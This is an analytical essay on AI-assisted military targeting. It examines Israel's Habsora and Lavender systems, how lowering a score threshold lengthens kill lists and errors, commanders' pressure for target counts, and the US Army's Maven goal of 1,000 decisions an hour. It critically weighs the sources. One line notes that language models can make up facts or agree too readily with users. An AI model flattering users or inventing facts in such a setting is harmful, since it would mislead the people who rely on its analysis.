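The army's defenders can also point to the speed of its targeting. Ynet describes a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli soldiers who hadn't seen the squad. Within six minutes, a sensor detected the squad, the directorate confirmed its position and a jet killed its members. The account comes from the army, but speed matters in such a case, and soldiers would have died if the process had been slower. Very little of the argument about Habsora concerns this kind of target.

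Of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, the army classed 1,329 as "power targets", which +972 Magazine describes as high-rises, universities, banks, government offices and similar buildings. One source who had taken part in earlier wars said that his superiors asked for "high-rise buildings with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". A former intelligence official said that Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find a way. If these two unnamed sources are right, the supply of such targets depended mostly on how many the army asked for. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force was striking whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

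Some of the reported rates apply only to brief periods. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers and commanders, calculated that the army was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Over a full day that would come to 2,880 targets, more than the army reported for the first five days combined, so he must have been describing short bursts.

### Whether anyone answered for the number

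Kochavi and the army's spokespeople reported rates of target production, and there is good reason to think that producing targets quickly was a goal. The army founded the directorate so that it wouldn't run out of targets, and the way to judge its success was to compare the number of new targets with the number struck. That goal doesn't require a fixed daily quota, and the officers who have talked to journalists don't mention one.

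The evidence that staff were judged by the number of targets they produced comes from one person, who had worked in the directorate. The source told +972 Magazine that it was like a factory, where staff followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target. The view among staff, the source said, was that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The testimony describes what people in the unit believed. It doesn't establish that anyone lost a promotion over a low count, and the quotation is undated, so it may describe 2021 or 2023. But Campbell's mechanism can operate as long as people believe that the number matters to their superiors.

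They had some reason to believe it. Kochavi told Ynet that a senior general had once said to him, "Enough already, artificial intelligence doesn't win wars." After the 2021 war, Kochavi went back to the general and asked, "So, what were you saying?" Misztal recalled that senior commanders only wanted to talk about "the world's first AI war" after that conflict. Young analysts in a unit with that reputation could work out, without being told, what would please their commanders.

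A second unnamed source, a former intelligence officer, told +972 Magazine that Habsora put "emphasis on quantity and not on quality", and that the person who checked each target before an attack did not need to spend long on it. The army told the magazine that it followed international law, attacked military targets and did not attack civilians, and that Hamas used the population as a human shield. It also listed the warnings it had given. It neither confirmed nor denied the claim about how the directorate assessed its staff.

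The Washington Post reported that in the early days of the war about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory", and that vetting a recommendation from Habsora or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. If each soldier worked an eight-hour shift, they worked a total of 2,400 hours a day, or 16 hours for each of the 150 daily targets that Ynet says the directorate produced. Much of that time must have gone on collecting intelligence and on candidates that never became targets. Even so, a shortage of staff doesn't explain a three-minute check. Either somebody had decided that three minutes was enough, or the analysts had far more than 150 candidates a day to vet, perhaps because Lavender was adding thousands of names.

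Supporters of the army had cited almost the same figure as praise. The Jerusalem Post wrote before the war that the directorate could "incriminate" a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours. It acknowledged that this could cause errors or lower standards, but understood that the army believed its standards were higher than ever.

None of this separates the effect of counting targets from the other pressures on the army. After 7 October the army was angry, frightened and fighting a war on a scale that the directorate had never rehearsed, according to Ynet. A source told +972 Magazine that a senior intelligence officer had told his staff the goal was to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible", and that the army had greatly relaxed its limits on harm to civilians. An army in that state would probably have hurried its checks even if nobody had counted the targets it produced.

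### The argument inside the army over quality

The dispute over the quality of the software's targets began years before the war. The Washington Post's account of it relies almost entirely on anonymous former officers, some of whom lost the argument and may hold a grudge against Sariel.

They described an internal audit that found that some of the Arabic-language systems didn't recognize important slang. Hamas members often said *batikh*, watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Another audit found that a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Such flaws in the material that goes into Habsora make errors in the final targets more likely, but the audits don't measure how often those errors occur, since an analyst might catch a bad translation before it reaches the bank.

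The officers also said that Sariel's reorganisation weakened work that the target count didn't measure. By October 2023, 60 percent of Unit 8200 worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier, and the unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border, but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders consider the focus on AI a significant reason the attack surprised Israel. They may be right, though intelligence services missed surprise attacks long before they had machine learning. A unit's daily target count can rise even as its ability to warn of attacks declines.

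The army told The Washington Post that it was "off the mark" to claim its use of AI endangered lives. It said that compiling information better made the process more accurate, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. Misztal argued that finding enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The war had by then lasted 14 months, which doesn't support his argument, though it might have lasted longer without the software. Mimran called AI a game-changer for pace but didn't think it was one for quality. He still thinks Western armies have to adopt it to keep up with rivals such as China.

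The army could have settled much of this by using its own files to compare the errors in targets that came from algorithms with the errors in those that came from people. But a former senior official said the daily reports that commanders used to review potential targets did not mark which ones came from algorithms. An analyst could click through to the underlying evidence for a single target, but the official was "not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference".

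## Lavender: how a threshold sets the number of human targets

Habsora mostly directs analysts to particular sites, and each suggestion depends on some sign at the site, such as the fabric Hamas used to hide buried rockets. According to Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender instead scores people, giving almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a number from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Someone in the army then picks a threshold, and everyone above it is a suspected militant. Lowering the threshold immediately lengthens the list without any new intelligence, whereas NATO's planners in 1999 had to find another site to add a target.

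Habsora's algorithms may well score sites in a similar way, so the two systems probably differ more in what an analyst can check afterwards than in their mathematics. An analyst can confirm that a tunnel entrance exists, but whether a man belongs to Hamas depends partly on how the army defines membership, and people also move house and lend each other phones.

### How the scoring works

Most of the public detail comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find people to attack. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, he says some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything Israel does in this war is justified. So not all of his sources have a motive to make the army look bad.

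Engineers give the software data on known members of the two groups. It picks out traits these people share and rates everyone else by their resemblance to them. In his book, Yossi Sariel recommends such a machine without naming Lavender and lists possible traits, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a machine of this kind, which he said the army had used in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

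The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*). Engineers have confirmed examples of only one group, here the militants, and treat the rest of the population as unknown. This is reasonable when nobody has a list of confirmed civilians. But without one, the engineers can't directly count how many civilians the software wrongly marks, so somebody has to check a sample of the results by hand.

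### What happens when the cut-off moves

Suppose an army scores everyone in an invented city, and that somebody later finds out who really belonged to the armed group.

| Score | People | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 80 to 89 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| 70 to 79 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a cut-off of 90, the list has 1,000 names, 50 of them (5 percent) wrongly marked. If the army lowers the cut-off to 80, the list doubles to 2,000 names, but the number wrongly marked rises sixfold, to 300. At 70, the list has 4,000 names, and 1,300 of them, nearly a third, are wrongly marked.

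The exact figures are invented, but the pattern isn't an accident. Suppose a list of N people has an error rate of e₁, and the army adds the next N people, who have an error rate of e₂:

errors before = N × e₁

errors after = N × e₁ + N × e₂

If the score has any predictive value, people below the old cut-off are less likely to be members than people above it. So e₂ is higher than e₁, and the number of errors more than doubles when the list doubles.

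Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 in the invented city is partly a success, because it finds 750 more real members. But a quarter of the names it adds are wrong, and an army has to test those names separately to find this out. If it tests the whole list, it finds that 85 percent of the names are right, which may sound acceptable.

### What the six officers described

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there, which was manageable for a few dozen names. After 7 October 2023, Abraham's sources said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, and it couldn't research tens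 of thousands of people by hand. Commanders chose to widen the category, and Lavender made it practical to do so.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved the system for general use. From then on, the sources said, they had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. Four of the six officers said the list held 37,000 people at its peak, according to *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) in the Guardian, which had the testimony before it was published.

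A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day. He was only checking that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. A strike still required an estimate of the harm to other people, so the 20 seconds cover one stage and not the whole path to an attack. (The Guardian's version seems to give this remark to a different officer from the one who praised the machine's coldness, while +972 Magazine attributes both to B.)

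At 20 seconds a name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour a name, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 shifts. Even the shortest vetting time that people gave The Washington Post, three minutes, is nine times as long as B.'s 20-second check.

One source defended the arrangement, saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but nobody could verify every junior militant during a war, so the army had to accept some mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right. None of the sources reported an error rate for lists made by hand, so Lavender's ten percent error rate could be better or worse than what angry and exhausted officers would have managed.

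### What 90 percent means for a list of 37,000

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 people included 3,700 who were wrongly marked. This figure is not an estimate of how many people were wrongly killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The size of the sample matters least. If "several hundred" means 300, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

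The true error rate would then probably lie between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, which comes to between 2,400 and 5,000 people.

This calculation assumes that staff drew the sample from the list of 37,000, but they may not have. They took the sample about two weeks into the war, whereas 37,000 was a peak, and B. said the total kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". If the list was shorter and the cut-off higher when they took the sample, the names added later were probably wrong more often, as in the invented city. Because so few of Gaza's residents were fighters, a small change in the share of non-fighters wrongly marked makes a large difference to the list. Wrongly marking 3,700 of roughly 2.27 million non-fighters is an error rate of about one in 600. If a lower cut-off raised this to one in 200, over 11,000 people would be wrongly marked.

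The checkers' standard for a correct identification is also uncertain. Abraham reports that they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as its armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

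The size of the list gives some reason to suspect that the definition of "Hamas operative" was broad. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 real militants. But before the war, American and Israeli officials estimated that Hamas's armed wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, the Guardian reports. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, another 3,300 would have to come from Islamic Jihad. That is possible, and the estimates may have been too low, but a system that misses nobody would be remarkable. A broad definition seems at least as likely.

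A check of names would also miss errors that arise afterwards. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person and his family. A strike could therefore hit the wrong person even when Lavender was right about the target. According to an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, the reported traits, such as similar names or a second-hand phone, can describe civilians whose lives happened to overlap with a militant's.

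### When commanders wanted more targets

B. said the work was automated because of a constant demand for targets. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets.' They really shouted at us." He and his colleagues went through their list quickly. On a day when nobody had a high enough score, he said, they "attacked at a lower threshold".

B. also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. The list grows when the army counts more kinds of people as militants, as well as when it lowers the cut-off and accepts weaker evidence that someone is a militant.

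A different officer told Abraham about a third way to get more targets. The army used other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", to track people on the list and send an alert when they came home. Because the number of attacks had dropped, this officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, which made them more likely to die even though he had learned nothing new about them that day. The decision made sense to him then, but "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision".

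Of all the reported cases, this one shows most clearly how wanting more targets led to changing who counted as a target. An officer changed a setting or copied more names from one system to another, without having to falsify a file or invent a source. Each person on the new list could still have a score and be processed under an approved procedure. The shouting also comes close to the reprimand that Campbell's mechanism mostly depends on, although none of the officers mentioned a daily quota.

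The evidence for the moving cut-off is thin. In Abraham's article it comes from B. alone. The Guardian worked from the same interviews, so its report isn't a second source. The officer with the 1,200 names offers the best support, because he independently describes the same habit and admits his own part in it.

Another officer, C., seems to contradict B. He said nobody minded if a strike fell through, because "the targets never end" and another 36,000 were waiting. General Clark had wanted a long list in 1999 for much the same reason. B. and C. may both be right if they served at different times or under different cut-offs, since the cut-off determines whether the list runs out.

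The sources also disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior militants went on. E. said they lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the army reportedly approved Lavender for general use about two weeks in, so by E.'s account the strikes would have mostly ended by then. Another source said it was only some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza, that the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army attacked far fewer people under the loosest rules than a list of 37,000 suggests.

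Pressure for more bombing also came from the top of the government. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's commander, told ministers that the army had struck 1,500 targets so far. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi said the army did not have that many approved, and Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats this account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and argues that AI closed the gap between the destruction the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. The exchange suggests where the pressure began, but it came well before the army approved Lavender for general use, and Netanyahu was asking for more destruction, with or without targets.

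### The army's denial and the later checks

In its published reply to the Guardian, the IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In a longer explanation, issued in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) states that an analyst may not identify someone as a target only because he is in the database. An authorised intelligence officer must also approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm in that case.

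Much of this can be true even if the officers' account is too. A list of suspects is not a list of confirmed militants, and the army mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The army also told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is harder to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture. He described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a threshold, which is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word. Perhaps he was talking about a different system, or the army means something narrower by "predict".

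Tal Mimran, the former government adviser who estimated Habsora's output, and his fellow academic Gal Dahan call the use of these tools a very preliminary step. They say a recommendation then goes to a "target room", where more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine it, and the lawyers or the commander sometimes send it back. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott summarises their argument and tries to reconcile it with the press reports. Elliott thinks the army correctly describes what it built the tools for and how the process should work, while the anonymous officers describe what happened in the first weeks, when a tool for organising intelligence came to be used for approving targets.

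Elliott supports this with the air force's claim that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. He considers that too little for careful review, though it is still 50 times as long as B.'s check. Many of those early targets probably came from the existing target bank. The 100 hours also ended before the army approved Lavender for general use, so the figures are better evidence of general haste than of how officers used Lavender.

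Cox, a former military lawyer who has reviewed thousands of target files, replied sharply that armies do not need a lawyer to read every file and that well-trained commanders can raise legal problems themselves. He also objected to treating unnamed sources' claims as established fact, and thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the army cared about the law and was using technology to comply with it. Cox is right that Elliott's reconciliation takes the officers at their word. But the later checks that Mimran and Dahan describe would not necessarily solve the problem either. A lawyer can ask whether a strike on a militant is lawful, but needs to see the underlying intelligence to discover that the man is not a militant.

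### The 2026 film and the army's response

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence. Abraham said that the Guardian's editors had access to the raw material and that the film-makers had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026).

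The army sent a representative to a screening and issued a ten-page response on 1 October. According to Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, it repeated that Lavender is "not a database of targets approved to strike" and said AI had never independently selected targets. It argued that intelligence staff see only the early stages of the process and were speculating about the rest. The Guardian replied that some of the witnesses had taken part in operations and final authorisation, according to *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle that is hostile to the film.

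The army's objection is weaker against the claims about the cut-off, because B. and his colleagues worked in the intelligence stage, where people are scored and marked, and would have seen this first-hand. The army has confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts use it, but it has not published the sample check or a record of the cut-offs.

The film's 24 witnesses add less independent evidence about Lavender than their number suggests. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that they discuss many subjects, including house burnings by ground troops, and that some of the allegations repeat Abraham's earlier articles. It mentions one witness who describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. Because the witnesses are all anonymous, viewers can't tell whether he is one of the six officers from 2024.

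## The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The US Army wanted its units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. It set this goal during exercises in which soldiers fired at practice targets, whereas the Israeli officers who described Lavender were working through lists of names in the first weeks of a war, with superiors shouting for more. A decision not to attack counted as much as a decision to attack. The Army's wording avoids some of the problems of counting targets, but headline writers soon dropped it.

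### An inflatable tank in North Carolina

The goal came out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in December 2020. The corps is a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that commands several divisions and deploys abroad at short notice. General Michael Kurilla, then its commander, told his staff that he wanted the army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*.

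In the first exercise, soldiers and Marines ran an algorithm over commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. They passed its location to a Marine missile system, which hit it. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference that by August 2024 the corps could complete one in under a minute.

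Neither Army Times nor MeriTalk (2024), which also covered his talk, explains when the timing started and stopped. The improvement is in the delay for a single target, so it doesn't show how many targets the corps could handle in an hour, or how the algorithm would have performed on a real tank under a camouflage net.

The corps repeated the exercise about every three months, starting with simulations and working up to live fire. Cogbill said it retested the algorithms every 90 days and sent them back to the companies for changes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes company engineers working alongside soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had slipped, which suggests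 they cared about more than their hourly total.

### How a target moves through Maven

These exercises shaped the Maven Smart System. Before it, analysts consulted several disconnected systems, and some analysts worked from printouts. CSIS reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

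Maven puts the feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Once an analyst accepts a mark from the computer-vision models, the file goes to the people who choose targets, then to a unit that can fire, and then back to analysts, who record the damage. Everyone in this chain uses the same software but sees only what their role and security clearance allow.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The arithmetic behind this split is the best argument for high rates, though the split is surely a guess and Cukor is hardly neutral. If an analyst spends 97 minutes gathering data on a site and 3 minutes thinking about it, software that removes nine-tenths of the gathering cuts the job from 100 minutes to 12.7. The analyst can then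 handle nearly eight times as many sites and still think about each one for as long as before.

### Twenty people and 2,000 people

Probasco reports that in the exercises the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

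Even a tenfold saving in labour, let alone a hundredfold one, would change how armies staff their headquarters. But Probasco doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the report, calls it "artillery firing efficiency" in an online summary, which is more specific but still gives no unit. Probasco had a reason to leave out details, since American forces were still using the system.

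The 2003 cell was also working in a war, against an enemy who hid and shot back, while the corps was looking for practice targets in an exercise it had designed itself. The figure of 20 covers only the corps's targeting cell. At least 21 companies helped to build the software, and some of their engineers attended exercises to help the soldiers use it. It isn't clear whether the 2,000 included people in similar supporting jobs.

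The corps supplied the research team with data from Maven. The team worked under an agreement between CSET, the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the laboratory had helped to develop a platform for Maven. Outsiders have only one assessment to rely on, and people with a stake in the project helped to produce it, though this does not make the result wrong.

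CSIS and CSET's 2026 brief on other uses of such software have since repeated the comparison. Vice Admiral Whitworth directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's imagery work. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), he said that the team had matched and even exceeded the 2003 performance, but he gave no figure. None of the three sources adds a new measurement to the original claim.

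### A decision can be a dismissal

Probasco writes that after these results, army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". In May 2025, Whitworth described the goal in almost the same words and said army leaders were still trying to reach it.

The goal counts dismissals as decisions. If the software marks 1,000 vehicles in an hour and the staff dismiss 850 as buses, farm lorries or wrecks, they have made 1,000 decisions but chosen 150 targets. People on the ground are safer if a headquarters dismisses the 850 wrong marks quickly than if the marks stay on a list. An officer working to this goal also gains nothing by approving a doubtful case, because a dismissal adds just as much to the total.

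Defense News published the story on 21 August 2024 as *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets per hour*. According to the subheading, one goal was for a team of 20 or fewer to "identify and strike" that many. Army Times ran what seems to be the same article with "probe" in place of "hit". It quoted the CSET report as saying the hope was to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". That isn't Probasco's wording, but it correctly counts decisions rather than targets.

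The word "hit" in the Defense News subheading wrongly counts decisions to dismiss a target as attacks. The subheading also combines two separate statements. The team of 20 matched the performance of 2003, while the 1,000 decisions an hour were a hope for "firing units", and Probasco doesn't say how many staff that would take. A team that hit 1,000 targets an hour would strike as many each hour as American forces did on the whole first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

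The army's measure counts dismissals, so a worse detector can raise the total. If the software begins to mark every tractor in the district, the staff will make hundreds of extra decisions an hour that are correct but useless. The term "high-quality" is presumably meant to rule this out, but neither Probasco nor Whitworth explains how to measure the quality of a decision.

From the spring of 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided any suggestion that the United States had joined the war. Kraus reports that it passed on 70 on some days and 267 on its record day. A unit making 1,000 decisions an hour would reach 267 in 16 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 267 were only the points the corps chose to pass on, and it must have dismissed many others. The Ukrainians also had a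 limited number of rockets to fire, however quickly the points arrived.

There is no sign that anyone's career depended on reaching 1,000. Kurilla did hold Cukor accountable for the efficiency of targeting, along with Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work inside the corps. He judged their progress by that efficiency rather than by whether they delivered pieces of the software on schedule. Probasco admires the approach and recommends that leaders hold such teams to measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance.

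This is good advice for a software project, since a team can meet every deadline and still produce something that soldiers won't use. But efficient targeting shows only that the software works. For a commander fighting a war, it is still a measure of performance, like a count of destroyed warehouses. An officer who spends years treating targeting efficiency as the result that matters could easily keep doing so in wartime.

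### Seconds per decision

The best-known hourly figures are older than the 1,000-decision goal. In February 2024 Manson reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The time available for each check is:

seconds per check = (people × 3,600) ÷ (decisions per hour × checks per decision)

| Pace | Who checks | Seconds per check |
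|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour, without Maven | One operator | 120 |
| 80 an hour, with Maven | One operator | 45 |
| 1,000 an hour | 20 people, one for each decision | 72 |
| 1,000 an hour | 20 people, two for each decision | 36 |
| 1,000 an hour | One commander who approves everything | 3.6 |

If 20 people make 1,000 decisions an hour, each has 72 seconds per decision, compared with 45 for Bloomberg's operator. At that operator's rate of 80 an hour, 13 people could reach 1,000, while without Maven it would take 34. The goal is therefore less extreme than it sounds, provided that all 20 people spend the whole hour making decisions. In practice, some of them would be directing sensors, talking to the firing units or taking breaks. If half are free to make decisions, each has 36 seconds per decision, or 18 if two people must check each one.

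An average also doesn't show how the staff divide their time. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are easy (perhaps a tank alone in a field) and take ten seconds each, the staff can spend ten and a half minutes on each of the other 100 (perhaps a lorry parked beside a clinic). Defenders of the goal presumably want it to work this way. But it depends on the staff recognising a hard case within the first ten seconds, and a tired person going through a long list is likely to get that wrong.

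Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an artillery targeting officer who was sceptical of the software at first but was later won over. He found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target, and described his agreement with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson thinks people are quietly losing the ability to cross-check. Her example doesn't prove that he accepted anything he should have rejected, since a run of easy, correct detections would look the same. But a person who can't see the reason for a detection has little to check it against, however much time the schedule allows.

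General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps after Kurilla, expects automation to remove the problem instead. He told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated".

### How many would be wrong

The same Bloomberg reporting put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. Combining these scores with the hourly rates gives a rough idea of what was at stake in 2024:

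Without Maven: 30 × 0.84 ≈ 25 right and 5 wrong each hour

With Maven, if the operator accepts everything: 80 × 0.60 = 48 right and 32 wrong

With Maven, if the operator's checks restore human accuracy: 80 × 0.84 ≈ 67 right and 13 wrong

Real results could fall outside this range, because the rates and the scores may come from different tests. But even with human-level checking, wrong sign-offs per hour more than double because there are more sign-offs. Keeping them at about five an hour would require 94 percent accuracy at 80 sign-offs an hour, and 99.5 percent at 1,000. A process that is 95 percent accurate, well above either score from 2024, still makes 50 errors in 1,000 targets and 250 in 5,000.

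Errors per hour are the wrong thing to count if the list of targets stays the same length. If an enemy has 1,000 launchers, a force that finds them all in an hour makes the same 50 mistakes as one that takes a month, and it stops the rockets sooner. But the total number of errors grows when a faster process leads a force to attack targets it would otherwise never have reached, as happened when Israel's Targeting Directorate gained the capacity to look for junior members of Hamas.

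A recognition score also doesn't show how many attacks would be wrong. A score of 60% could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images and missed the other 40, which would mainly endanger one's own soldiers. Or it could mean that 60 of every 100 things Maven marked as tanks were tanks, and people would have to catch the other 40. Tech Brew, which attributes the scores to US military testing, gives the example of mistaking a truck for a tree, which could be either kind of error.

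If the 60 percent describes the marks, the result depends on the people who check them. A careful team and a hurried team might each receive 1,000 marks, 400 of them false, and recognise every real tank. The careful team dismisses 360 of the false marks and approves 640 targets, of which 40 are wrong. The hurried team dismisses 200 and approves 800, of which 200, or one in four, are wrong. Both teams have made 1,000 decisions in the hour, so they would score equally on the army's measure.

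Maven may no longer score 60 percent. If the developers kept to the 90-day cycle, they have revised the algorithms about ten times since Bloomberg published the figure. Newer scores are hard to find, and Tech Brew was still citing the 2024 ones in an article about the war with Iran. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically, but supports this with features and user numbers.

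In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and that everyone wants "a report card". He then proposed to measure a year's progress by how quickly the models run, and reported that their time lag had fallen by 80 percent. A faster model is useful, but it can be wrong just as often as a slower one. He also announced that his agency had accredited two AI models, one of which Maven uses. The agency must therefore have assessed them against some standard, but the public can't tell from the accreditation how they scored.

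The evidence probably exists in government files. The project hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, and those tests should show how accuracy has changed in each kind of terrain and weather. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA announced a study of how effectively the agency had integrated Maven (DoD OIG, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, 2024). In a podcast with a former Pentagon adviser, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argued that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't, and that an assurance that a human will always decide is not enough.

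### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

In 2026 GZERO Media, citing Manson, reported a larger number. It said Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day with them. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book described a fivefold increase in "targeting speed", on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

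If the two gains multiply, the official was describing a rise from about 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000. The CSIS explainer's unsourced tenfold increase may also come from this official. If so, several of the most quoted numbers about Maven come from one unnamed person at an agency that helped run it.

"Process" could refer to almost any stage between the first sighting and the strike, but the 5,000 are most likely candidate targets, because GZERO Media places AI's help in the steps before anyone authorises a strike. They could also be approved targets, or files that passed through some step between candidate and approval. They can't be raw detections, because Whitworth said his agency gets millions of those a day. They are almost certainly not strikes either, since even on the first day of the war with Iran American forces struck only about a fifth as many targets.

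The claimed fivefold gain is plausible if reading and sorting had been the bottleneck, and it need not have taken any time from human judgment. Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models could absorb thousands of detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

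The figure of 5,000 targets a day is also smaller than it looks. A unit that made 1,000 decisions an hour around the clock would make 24,000 a day, nearly five times as many. With 20 people on duty day and night, one person could spend almost six minutes on each of the 5,000 targets. But nobody has published how many people handle them. It is also not known whether Maven has ever produced that many in a day, in a war or an exercise, or whether the official was estimating what it could do. The claim doesn't include an error rate, and the language models can introduce mistakes that computer vision doesn't make, such as made-up facts or answers that agree too readily with the user.

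### Tests that measured quality as well

The US Air Force has done more than the Army to publish figures on speed and quality together. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies built AI tools and officers tried them in simulated battles.

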